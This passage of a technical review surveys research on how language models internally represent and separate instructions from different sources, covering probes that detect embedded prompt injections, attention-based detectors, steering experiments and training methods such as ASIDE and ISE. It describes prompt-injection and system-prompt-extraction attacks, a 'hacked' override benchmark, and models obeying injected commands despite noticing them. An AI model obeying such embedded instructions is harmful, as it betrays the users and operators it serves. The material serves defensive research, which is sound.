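The presence probe best detects instructions that the models ignored, while attention diversion best detects those they followed. Gupta and Tembey take this to mean that recognising an instruction differs from being influenced by it. A crude demand to reveal the system prompt is easy to recognise, which may help the model refuse. A subtler instruction may be harder to recognise but still influence the answer.

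As with the spam comment, a high reading from a presence probe is not evidence that the model has failed to keep instructions apart. A low reading also does not guarantee that the command has no influence.

The signals do not divide as cleanly as this explanation suggests. The exposure probe is also a linear probe trained to detect presence, and it uses an activation from almost the same place as the presence probe, yet it does better on the instructions that the models followed. The two probes use different layers and training data, so part of the pattern may come from the data. A simpler problem with the concept readout is that it includes activations from the first 20 tokens of the answer, where a model that refuses an instruction may already be describing it as an injection.

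The followed and ignored instructions also differ in wording. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed prompts with versions containing a more forceful directive. These account for 53 of the 800 instructions that Qwen followed, but 234 of the 569 that Gemma followed. The extra text could draw attention by itself. It cannot explain much of the result for Qwen, although the remaining prompts may differ in other ways, such as length.

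The scores also come from adapted methods. Ye and colleagues measured how much tool output resembled user text, whereas Gupta and Tembey measured how much part of a user message resembled system text. The exposure probe was trained on agents working through many steps but then used to score single prompts. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, say that the results compare their adaptations, not the original methods.

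The AUROCs above compare each group with harmless prompts, so they don't show whether followed instructions can be distinguished from ignored ones. Gupta and Tembey describe another 2026 study, *BASIS*, that makes this comparison in six models. Its probe for detecting embedded instructions had an AUROC of 1.000, but when the same probe's score was used to predict which instructions the model would follow, the AUROC was only 0.707. A probe trained to predict whether the model would follow an instruction reached 0.953. These results support the distinction between an instruction's presence and its influence, without relying on five methods trained on different data.

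### What a shift of attention shows

The attention measure comes from *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which found that when an embedded instruction is present, some attention heads (the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer) shift weight from the original instruction to the embedded one.

To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple embedded command. They kept a head only if the command greatly reduced its attention to the original instruction. The average without the command, minus four standard deviations, had to exceed the average with it, plus four standard deviations. About three of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed. They then used these heads' average attention to the original instruction to detect embedded instructions in two public collections, with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 across five models. Types of embedded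 instruction that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction.

If a model keeps instructions apart by position and selects one through attention, its attention weights should show the selection. However, these weights measure influence only roughly. A head's output also depends on the vector it computes from each token, so a large weight on a short vector may have little effect. Attention to a document also doesn't show that the model is obeying a command inside it, because the model must attend to the document to summarise it.

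How well the measure works also depends heavily on the type of prompt. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools to read material such as bank records and messages. The average AUROC across the same five models was 0.57, compared with 0.97 on short prompts. They attribute the drop to the long, structured tool outputs. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples, and the study received funding from HiddenLayer, another security company, where Kawasaki has an address.

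They got better results by giving each head its own weight, learned from examples. After training on AgentDojo tasks, this version reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on new ones. The weights learned on AgentDojo had little in common with those learned on other collections. In Qwen2-1.5B, the cosine similarities between them were 0.06 to 0.17, whereas weights from two resamplings of the AgentDojo data had a cosine similarity of 0.80. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low values, although the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. On AgentDojo, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's task when an embedded instruction was present, the opposite of the shift that Hung and colleagues described. Attention diversion may be one way an embedded instruction gains influence, but these results are evidence against treating it as a general sign.

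### Registering an instruction and acting on it anyway

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the exposure probes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They recorded eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, working through AgentDojo tasks. They labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an embedded instruction, regardless of what the model did next. They then trained linear probes on eight combinations of task type, system prompt and attack type, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

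The AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data. Still, the result extends to much larger models than Ye and colleagues studied. Similar probes reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on versions of two Qwen models not yet trained to act as assistants, so the signal doesn't depend on training a model to respect roles.

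A model can also follow an embedded instruction even when probes can clearly detect that instruction in its activations. In one test, another language model rewrote embedded instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that the tested model followed. Their existing probes detected these with AUROCs of 0.999 in Qwen3-8B and 0.992 in Gemma-4-31B.

Dong and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B at 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an embedded instruction. According to Gupta and Tembey, in 47.0% of these turns the reasoning contained an explicit warning about the risk, but the model still took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk. These figures are not compliance rates, because a model can take no defensive action without obeying the instruction. But it is hard to attribute the 47.0% to a failure to notice the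 instruction, since the model's reasoning included a warning about it.

The researchers call this a knowledge–action gap and tried to close it by inserting a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe gave a high score. In difficult AgentDojo tasks, this lowered the success rate of embedded instructions in Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, compared with 3.6% when the warning was inserted at every turn. Most of the benefit therefore came from the warning, and the probe mainly avoided needless warnings in ordinary tasks. The experiment shows that the model can resist embedded instructions when prompted to think about the danger, but not that its own computation ever uses the signal the probe detects.

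The signal also seems to represent different things in different models. Dong and colleagues had each model choose between a statement and its opposite, for 128 statements, and checked which choices best matched the probe's scores. The plain statement that a prompt injection risk was present was never the best match. In Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which covers both where the text came from and the fact that it is an instruction. In the three models that followed embedded instructions least often, the best matches were statements that such an instruction might be influencing the planned response. That fits the idea that a signal helps only when it bears on the next action, but eight models are too few to establish it.

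### Length, position and dataset

All these probes learned from prompts with and without embedded instructions, and the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to instructions. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show how misleading this can be in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process screenshots of web pages, to detect banners carrying malicious instructions. The probe distinguished screens with these banners from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. It could not tell malicious banners from banners with scrambled letters (AUROC 0.489), and it did somewhat better against banners with harmless commands (0.718).

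For instructions embedded in text, a classifier that used no activations reached an AUROC of 1.000. Its four inputs were the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last input is enough to identify the prompts with an added instruction, because adding one always lengthens the prompt. The probes on activations reached only 0.705 and 0.771, so they evidently didn't make full use of length. The classifier's perfect score shows that such a test can't establish that a probe detects meaning. The study covers one model and 20 test sequences, and Li and colleagues present its wider relevance as a conjecture.

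If malicious and harmless prompts come from different datasets, a probe can also do well by recognising the dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets and four models. Standard testing, which mixes prompts from all the datasets, gave AUROCs 8 to 16.5 points higher, on a scale of 100, than testing on a dataset the probe was not trained on. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

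Kawasaki and Lee found an even larger drop. Their classifiers on activations had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.99 on the type of data they were trained on, but averaged 0.58 on other types. Dong and colleagues report much better transfer, with an AUROC of 0.965 on about 15,000 turns from two other collections. The difference may come from the amount of data and the choice of layer. Kawasaki and Lee used only the last layer and, for AgentDojo, a few dozen examples, whereas Dong and colleagues used tens of thousands of turns and compared all layers. Dong and colleagues also found that the performance gap between training data and new conditions narrowed as they added examples, and they argue that large training sets make probes rely less on shortcuts.

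However, more data cannot remove a shortcut that works in every collection. A probe could succeed by detecting commands of any kind, because a tool result with an embedded instruction usually contains a command and one without may not. AgentDyn, one of the two other collections, includes helpful instructions in external material, which should lower such a probe's score, but the published score pools both collections. A better test for competing instructions would use the same sentence in the same document and change only the user's request. One prompt would ask the model to carry out the document's instructions, and the other would ask it to summarise them. A probe that separated these prompts before the model began to answer would be detecting whether the instruction was in force, since the sentence and its source would be identical.

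## Tests that alter the activations

A probe can read information that the model isn't using. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. They gave the model passages in Spanish that never named the language. They could read the word "Spanish" from the activations about equally often, whatever they asked about the passage. They then replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

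The same could happen with instructions. A model's activations might contain a record that the JSON instruction came from the system prompt, while the choice of format depends on something else. To test this, a researcher has to change the record and see whether the format of the answer changes.

### How the interventions work

Suppose an activation h is (2, 3) and we are interested in the direction v = (1, 0), so the component of h along v is 2. Researchers can change this component in several ways.

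- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv. With α = 1.5, the activation becomes (3.5, 3).
- Projection steering sets the reading to a chosen value T, using h + (T − v·h)v. With T = 5, the result is (5, 3).
- Ablation removes the direction, using h − (v·h)v, which leaves (0, 3).
- Patching copies an activation from another run, usually on a prompt that differs in one respect. If the other run has (4, 1), a full patch gives (4, 1), and a patch along v alone gives (4, 3).

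The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the answer with the unaltered model's answer. Patching uses values that the model really produces, whereas steering can push an activation well outside its normal range, which may make the text incoherent. Ablation can also produce abnormal values, such as a reading of 0 when the model's readings normally lie between 4 and 6. A random direction of the same length is therefore a useful control, since it shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

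### What would show causal independence

Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in JSON and in French, two instructions a model can follow at the same time. A researcher finds a direction for each instruction, then ablates each direction separately on new prompts and measures compliance with both instructions each time. The table gives invented compliance rates for two possible outcomes.

| Direction ablated | Independent: JSON, French | Shared mechanism: JSON, French |
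|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| JSON | 30%, 80% | 30%, 45% |
| French | 80%, 30% | 45%, 30% |

The middle column is a double dissociation, in which ablating the JSON direction reduces compliance only with the JSON instruction and ablating the French direction reduces compliance only with the French instruction. Both results are needed, because the first alone could occur if the French instruction were more robust to damage of any kind. Compliance should also start well below 100%, because a model that follows an instruction very reliably may comply just as often after the alteration has weakened the instruction's effect.

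An instruction that doesn't currently apply has no effect to remove, so it needs a different test. The researcher could alter the representation of the refund-form instruction at that instruction's tokens, then ask about planets in one run and refunds in another. If the instruction is independent of the JSON instruction, only the refund answer should change, and it should still be in JSON. Altering the JSON instruction should change the format of the refund answer, but the answer should still give the customer the right form.

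### Steering Llama towards the system prompt

Interventions on conflicts between system and user have not taken this form. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a single axis, from following the user to following the system. They used four of their 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They ran each conflict both ways, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user, which made eight conditions of 96 prompts.

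They compared several directions at layer 12. Four came from logistic regression probes, each trained to predict the winner of one conflict, and a fifth was the average of these four. The others came from a logistic regression probe trained on all the conflicts together and from a mass-mean probe. Their scores counted only intact answers. One setting had seemed to raise system compliance to 0.276, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

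| Direction added | System compliance among intact answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Mass-mean probe, which separated the outcomes best | 0.156 |
| Single-conflict probes, α = 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, α = 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, α = 7 | 0.530 |

The direction that best separated the activations was therefore almost useless for steering. This can happen when a mass-mean direction is nearly at right angles to the way activations move between the two outcomes, because adding it then does little to move an activation from one outcome toward the other. The comparison left out the difference in means, which follows that movement and would be a natural choice for steering. It also left out a random direction, although the weak results for the other probes partly make up for this.

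The average may have done so well because the four probes share a general signal that the system instruction will win, which averaging strengthens. If each probe has a cosine of 0.4 with that signal and the probes are otherwise orthogonal, their average has a cosine of 0.66 with it. But the average could also succeed without a shared signal. If the four probes were orthogonal to one another, their average would have a cosine of 0.5 with each, so steering at α = 7 would move the activations by 3.5 along each probe. Each conflict would then respond to its own probe, and a single probe would score poorly overall because it could move only two of the eight cells. Testing an average of three probes on the fourth conflict would help decide between these explanations.

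The results by cell give some evidence that the steering acts on the choice between roles. Both list cells and both greeting cells rose above 0.65. The same vector therefore favoured bullets when the system instruction was for bullets and numbers when it was for numbers, which a vector that promoted only one format could not do.

For the JSON and tense conflicts, steering changed the output in only one arrangement each. It could stop the model from writing JSON at the user's request, but it could not make the model write JSON at the system's request. The paper's opening diagram shows steering producing valid JSON in this second case, but the measured result stayed at the floor. For tense, the arrangement that didn't change was apparently the one where the system asked for the past tense. In these two conflicts, the steering vector may only be pushing the model towards ordinary present-tense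 prose.

The present-tense score is also doubtful, because the scoring program counted any answer without past-tense verbs as present tense. In one example at α = 5, a user asked for ways to save money, and the steered model replied in the future tense that the user would not be able to find any. The program counted this as following the system's instruction to use the present tense.

The cell scores don't average to 0.530 either. Four of the cells that moved scored 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67, and the other two exceeded 0.65, so the average over all eight should be at least 0.59. The overall figure pools the intact answers, so it would fall below that average if steering broke more answers in the cells where it worked. Steering would have to break about a third of the answers in those cells to account for the difference.

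Balp-Straffon and colleagues say their causal evidence is limited to one model and four conflicts. In these tests, they show that an internal direction can influence which instruction the model follows. They don't show that the two instructions have independent representations, because in these conflicts following the system's instruction nearly always means not following the user's.

### A vector that ignored roles

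Llama readily obeys an instruction attributed to a majority, so Zeng tried to make it treat the system's instruction the same way. Zeng took the average activation on prompts that set a majority against a minority, subtracted the average on prompts that set the system against the user, and added the difference to the activations on system–user prompts.

Steering did not reliably make the model follow the system instruction. In one test, the question was the capital of China, and the two instructions asked for fewer than five words and at least 30. When the system instruction asked for the short answer, strong steering shortened the answer, but by α = 8 the model had stopped answering the question and by α = 10 it was writing ungrammatical text. A random vector of the same magnitude also shortened answers in this case. When the system instruction asked for the long answer, steering still shortened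 it, which moved the model further from that instruction.

Another pair of instructions limited how often the model could use the word "like". When the system instruction required at least ten uses and the user instruction required fewer than two, steering at α = 8 produced 20 uses. When the instructions were swapped, it produced 339, because the model repeatedly generated a phrase containing "like".

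Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. The examples are better evidence that the vector's effect doesn't depend on role than that it strengthens instruction following. The effect was in the same direction whichever role gave the instruction, but one answer used "like" 339 times in a loop, which is hard to count as following any instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' filter would have removed that answer. The evidence also consists mostly of individual examples.

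Zeng attributes the failure to the model representing system–user conflicts and social conflicts in orthogonal subspaces. A simpler explanation is that the vector mainly represents the difference in prompt format between the two kinds of conflict.

### Overriding an explicit request

Steering can also work by strengthening an instruction's content, without changing which source the model treats as having authority. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tested this with five pairs of programming tools, such as Python and C++, or the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy. They computed a difference in means for each pair and added it at every token in one layer. They chose the layer using half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

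In three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, the vectors often changed which tool the model used, even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other one. They worked more reliably for common tools such as Python and NumPy than for rarer ones such as CuPy and the Boost C++ libraries. Rahman and colleagues varied the steering strength for one pair of tools and found that stronger steering gave more control until the code became repetitive or incomplete.

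A model that writes Python under steering may still represent the instruction to use C++, because the added vector only has to outweigh that instruction's effect on the next word. Rahman and colleagues did not check whether the instruction was still decodable, so their result doesn't show whether steering erased the instruction or only outweighed it.

Their materials would suit a double dissociation test, though. A program can use NumPy for its calculations and Matplotlib for its charts, so a prompt could specify both. Steering towards CuPy should then change only the calculation library, and steering towards another charting library should change only the charting library.

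### An earlier switch between context and memory

The idea that one direction could control which of two sources a model uses predates these studies. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and asked for the capital. They instructed the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. The two sources were the statement in the prompt and the model's stored knowledge.

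They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this reliably. They then replaced the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token with those from a run with the opposite instruction, which switched the answer between London and Paris. However, the answer from the prompt mostly entered that token's residual stream only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select which source to use before it retrieves the answer from the prompt. If so, a weak signal for the losing answer at the last token need not mean that the model suppressed that answer.

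Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction u in layer 16. They adjusted u until copying the activation's component along u from a run with one instruction into a run with the other made the altered run produce the other run's answer. If h₁ is the activation in the altered run and h₂ is the activation in the other run, the patched activation is h₁ − (u·h₁)u + (u·h₂)u.

After finding the direction, the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the reading to 6 to favor the statement or −6 to favor stored knowledge. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no steering. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the version without fine-tuning, well above what that version achieved from written instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral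 7B.

This is the clearest case so far of a choice between sources that depends on roughly one number. But the false statement is information rather than an instruction, and Minder and colleagues left testing the direction's effect on instruction following to future work.

Later results suggest that the mechanism is more complex than a single switch. Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for prompt information and stored knowledge, and the best direction that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found for conflicts between system and user gave much weaker control than Minder and colleagues' direction. Part of that gap may come from the method. Minder and colleagues optimised their direction for its effect on the answer, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues built theirs from probes trained to predict the answer. Applying Minder and colleagues' method to system–user conflicts would be a fairer test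 of whether a similar switch controls them.

### Separable representations that do not act separately

Suppose a later part of the model computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are readings along two orthogonal directions. If one is 0.8 and the other is 0, the result is 0. If both are 0.8, the result is 0.6. The effect of each reading depends on the other, even though the directions are orthogonal and a probe could read both without error. An experimenter who raised a from 0 to 0.8 while b was 0 would conclude that a does nothing.

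In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open-weight model. Each prompt consisted of one instruction and a query. For instance, two prompts might name the same animal, but one would ask for its typical colour and the other whether it can fly.

The researchers ran the full prompt and recorded the residual stream at the instruction's last token. They then gave the model only the query, preceded by a filler token, and patched the recorded activations into the filler's position. If the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, the patch must have carried useful information about the instruction.

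Patching one layer usually helped only a little. Patching two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7 for the question about flying, could help more than the sum of their separate effects. Yet a linear probe trained on activations at the same token could distinguish the instructions with over 98% accuracy, even when the researchers reworded them.

The choice of measure could explain part of this result. Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly used the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which rises by 0.1 when a word moves from tenth to fifth place but by 0.5 when it moves from second to first. Two equal improvements in the underlying score can therefore seem to have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. This explanation is less likely because the same pattern appeared in the scores themselves. The statistical test covered only the ten layer combinations with the largest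 effects for each task, so it shows that strong interactions exist but not that they are typical.

These results weaken the case for using the geometry of representations to infer whether competing instructions function separately. Orthogonal representations may still depend on each other to have an effect, and altering one layer may have no effect even when the representation matters. If a double dissociation test found no effect, it would need to be repeated with several layers altered together. However, both patches in this study came from the same instruction, and each prompt contained only one instruction, so the results don't show that two competing instructions interact.

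Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that the model formed these representations before any instruction tuning, but that only the tuned versions used them to select how to process the query. If so, a model can have a separable representation that it doesn't yet use to follow the instruction.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues could alter activations in a closed model because they had access to it through Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns every word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. They found these directions by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the model's present and later output, averaged over 1,000 varied prompts. A high reading along the direction for "spider" means the activation would tend to make the model output "spider" at some point.

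To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In one prompt, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

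The researchers also split the usual representation of a concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Swapping the first part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same length.

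Comparing the angle between two representations can make them look almost unrelated even when they have the same effect on what the model says. Suppose each representation has length 1, and the part that affects what the model says accounts for 7% of its squared length. If that part is identical in both and the remainders are orthogonal, the cosine between the whole representations is only 0.07.

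One experiment comes fairly close to a competition between instructions. A prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and told Claude that the last outcome had made it happy in one version and sad in the other. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the lens mainly detected the one that suited the outcome. When the researchers swapped the representations of the two strategies, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

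So the lens directions carried the choice between two available strategies. This doesn't show that Claude had discarded the strategy it didn't use, which could have remained at earlier tokens or in the large part of the activation that the lens doesn't cover. The swap also removed one strategy and installed the other in a single step, so it can't show whether the two are causally independent. Neither strategy came from a more authoritative source than the other.

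Other experiments tested whether Claude can keep something out of its activations when told to. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence while either thinking about a concept or ignoring it. With no instruction about the concept, it almost never appeared in the lens. It appeared more often when Claude was told to ignore it, and most often when Claude was told to think about it. This suggests that Claude only partly suppressed the concept, at least in the part of the activations that the lens reads. In a separate example, Claude needed the lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept but not to name it, so the two tasks depended on different layers.

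The best-known example from this work involves no intervention. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it wrote the five numbers. Meanwhile, the lens detected words that tracked its progress, such as "halfway" and "done", alongside "thoughts", "consciousness" and "claude". In the last few layers, the lens instead detected the next word of the answer.

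These two instructions don't compete, because the model can count on the page while it processes the other request internally. The readout shows material related to both in a deployed model's activations during one answer. But it doesn't measure the angle between their representations or show that either could change without the other. It also may not show that Claude was carrying out the second instruction, because Gurnee and colleagues found elsewhere that merely mentioning a concept can make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

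## Models built to keep instructions apart

Researchers can build a separation between instructions into a model rather than search an ordinary model for one that may not exist. They can then compare the altered model with an otherwise similar one and measure how much the separation changes behaviour.

### Marking every token

A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that enters the first layer. The word "reply" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a web page, so the embedding contains no information about which one the word came from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, meaning text the model should process but not obey.

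Tokens in instructions keep their usual embedding, while tokens in data get a version in which each pair of numbers is rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). For example, an embedding of (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) when the token appears in data. Its length doesn't change, and the two versions are at right angles because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The rotation also loses no information, since rotating back recovers the original. This is close to the arrangement that the neuroscience suggests, in which irrelevant information stays at full strength but lies along a different direction.

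The rotation puts each word's data embedding at a right angle to that same word's instruction embedding, but it does not by itself give instructions and data separate subspaces. If another word's usual embedding happened to be (−1, 2), that word as an instruction would have the same embedding as the first word as data, though such a coincidence is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used addition instead of rotation in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE). ISE learns one vector for each source (system, user, data and the model's own output) and adds it to the embedding of every token from that source. If the vector for data were (0.5, −0.5), a data token with the embedding (2, 1) would become (2.5, 0.5). With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the four vectors add 16,384 parameters, which is negligible for a model with eight billion.

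In both methods, the application marks the source of each token, so an attacker who writes a fake system tag into a web page can't change the mark on the page's tokens. But the marks record only where text came from, so they would not help if a user asked the model to carry out the instructions in a document.

### Effects on behaviour

Zverev and colleagues tested both methods on six open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For comparison, they trained a standard version of each, with special tokens around the instructions and data and a prompt explaining which was which. All versions started from models without instruction tuning and trained on the same 51,800 examples of ordinary tasks, which contained no attacks that the models could have learned to recognise.

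The main test used 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part. To get a high separation score, a model has to carry out the inserted instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignore it when it is in the data part. The table gives the scores, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | Standard | Learned label (ISE) | Rotation (ASIDE) |
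|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

Rotation improved all six models by 12.3 to 44.1 points, with the largest gain in Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues describe the drawbacks as minor except for Mistral, which carried out 45.0% of test instructions before rotation and 25.3% after. However, Llama 3.1 8B also fell on this measure, from 70.3% to 63.0%. On AlpacaEval, which rates the general quality of answers, four of the rotated models scored below their standard versions, by at most 2.7 points. The ISE version had the highest AlpacaEval score in every case.

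Rotation also made prompt injection less successful. On one collection of attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and all six models improved. The improvement was less consistent on a benchmark where the injected command tells the model to print "hacked". When the command came both before and after the data, the average success rate fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral, and the other four models changed by less than one percentage point on average. Mistral may have resisted partly because it followed fewer instructions of any kind. On four benchmarks where the user attacks the model directly, rotation lowered the success rate by about 9 points on two, by 2.7 on a third and not at all on the fourth.

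Wu and colleagues had reported much better results for ISE. Llama-2-13B with ISE resisted 66.4% of the attacks that place the "hacked" command after the data, compared with 50.6% for a version with only special tokens. When Zverev and colleagues trained the same model with ISE and used the same kinds of attack, it resisted 55.8%, compared with 54.7% for the standard version. Most of the difference between the two studies comes from attacks that include a fake answer to the original task before the new instruction. The ISE model resisted 40.4% of these in the first study and 1.4% in the second. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, so ISE's benefit seems to depend on details of training.

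### Shortcuts in role training

A model that resists attacks may not have learned to tell sources apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, point out that training and test data usually put every attack in the user's message, so a model could succeed by recognising what attacks look like, regardless of where they appear.

To check this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it the hierarchy of instructions. They then gave it system prompts that required it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and added a sentence telling it to ignore these constraints. That sentence should have no effect in the user's message, but it has authority in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused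 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so the fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to roles.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples without attacks. Each user message could be read either as data for the system's task or as a separate request. For instance, the task might be to decide whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The right answer is "Hypothetical". The trained model resisted 90% of one set of attacks on a simulated password checker, up from 10% before training, but only 33% of two other sets.

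Some of the model's failures suggested that it identified roles by the type of task. For example, it obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, a task that had appeared in its training data as a system instruction. To test this, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that relied on roles should have changed its answers, but this model's answers stayed largely the same. Training on additional swapped examples raised resistance to the two weaker sets to 96% and 72%.

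The retrained model also used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the beginning of the prompt as the instruction. Adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task made the model much more likely to obey the user, while adding them after the task had less effect. In a simplified test, the first insertion reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%. To check whether the meaning of the added sentences caused this, the researchers also tried inserting empty tokens and, separately, changing only the position numbers that a transformer uses to locate tokens. In both cases, moving the task further from the beginning weakened its influence.

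More training examples can remove a known shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect others to take its place. They propose strengthening the real signal instead, by leaving a gap between the position numbers of the system part and those of the user part. If the system part ends at position 8, the user part would normally start at 9, but with a gap of 512 it starts at 521. The order within each part stays the same.

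Models trained with the gap resisted most attacks better. On the original examples, resistance to system prompt extraction rose from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma. Resistance to attempts to force the password checker to grant access rose less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. The gap also made models less sensitive to sentences inserted before the task, and it had little effect on accuracy with ordinary inputs. However, a model could use the gap as another positional shortcut. If every user token in training has a position above 512 and system prompts are short, the model could learn to treat everything above 512 as data. It might then treat the end of a long system prompt as data too.

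ASIDE could be open to the same objection, because the data in its training examples always came after the instruction. In one experiment, Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with an instruction planted in the data and replaced the instruction's rotated embeddings with the usual ones. The words and their position didn't change, but the model carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. The rotation therefore affects what the model does, independently of task type and position, which answers much of the objection.

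### A label or a right angle?

The rotation might work because it puts the two versions of each token at right angles, or only because it gives the model a reliable label. Evidence suggests that a label at the input isn't enough. Zverev and colleagues trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In half the prompts, they replaced the data with another instruction so the wording wouldn't reveal the answer. The probes were perfectly accurate on both the ISE and ASIDE models' embeddings. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the standard model's level for ISE but remained highest for ASIDE. ISE also did not consistently improve separation scores.

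The rotation's effect also persisted more strongly into later layers than ISE's did. At the last token, the cosine similarity between the activations of the rotated and standard models started near 0, rose to 0.8 at layer 8 and was about 0.7 at the final layer. For ISE, it exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. Training had therefore not simply taught the rotated model to undo the rotation.

Another probe, trained to distinguish instructions from task inputs, classified 39% of the planted instructions' tokens as instructions in the standard model and 15% in the rotated one. This is weaker evidence that the rotated model had stopped treating them as instructions, because the task inputs used to train its probe also had rotated embeddings, and the probe may only have been detecting the rotation.

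None of this isolates the effect of the right angle. A linear probe can separate two groups perfectly only if their averages differ, so the rotation must also shift the average embedding, much as an added label does. The rotation also moves every embedding by 1.41 times its length (about 3.2 in going from (2, 1) to (−1, 2)), whereas training determines the length of ISE's vector. ISE's vector is also probably close to orthogonal to most embeddings already, as unrelated directions usually are in a space with many dimensions.

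A better way to test whether the 90-degree angle matters would be to compare the rotation with adding a fixed vector that moves embeddings equally far. If the fixed vector worked equally well, the size and permanence of the mark would explain the benefit, rather than the angle. Comparing different rotation angles would not settle this, because changing the angle also changes how far each embedding moves. A 30-degree rotation moves it by only about half its length.

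### Training features to be almost orthogonal

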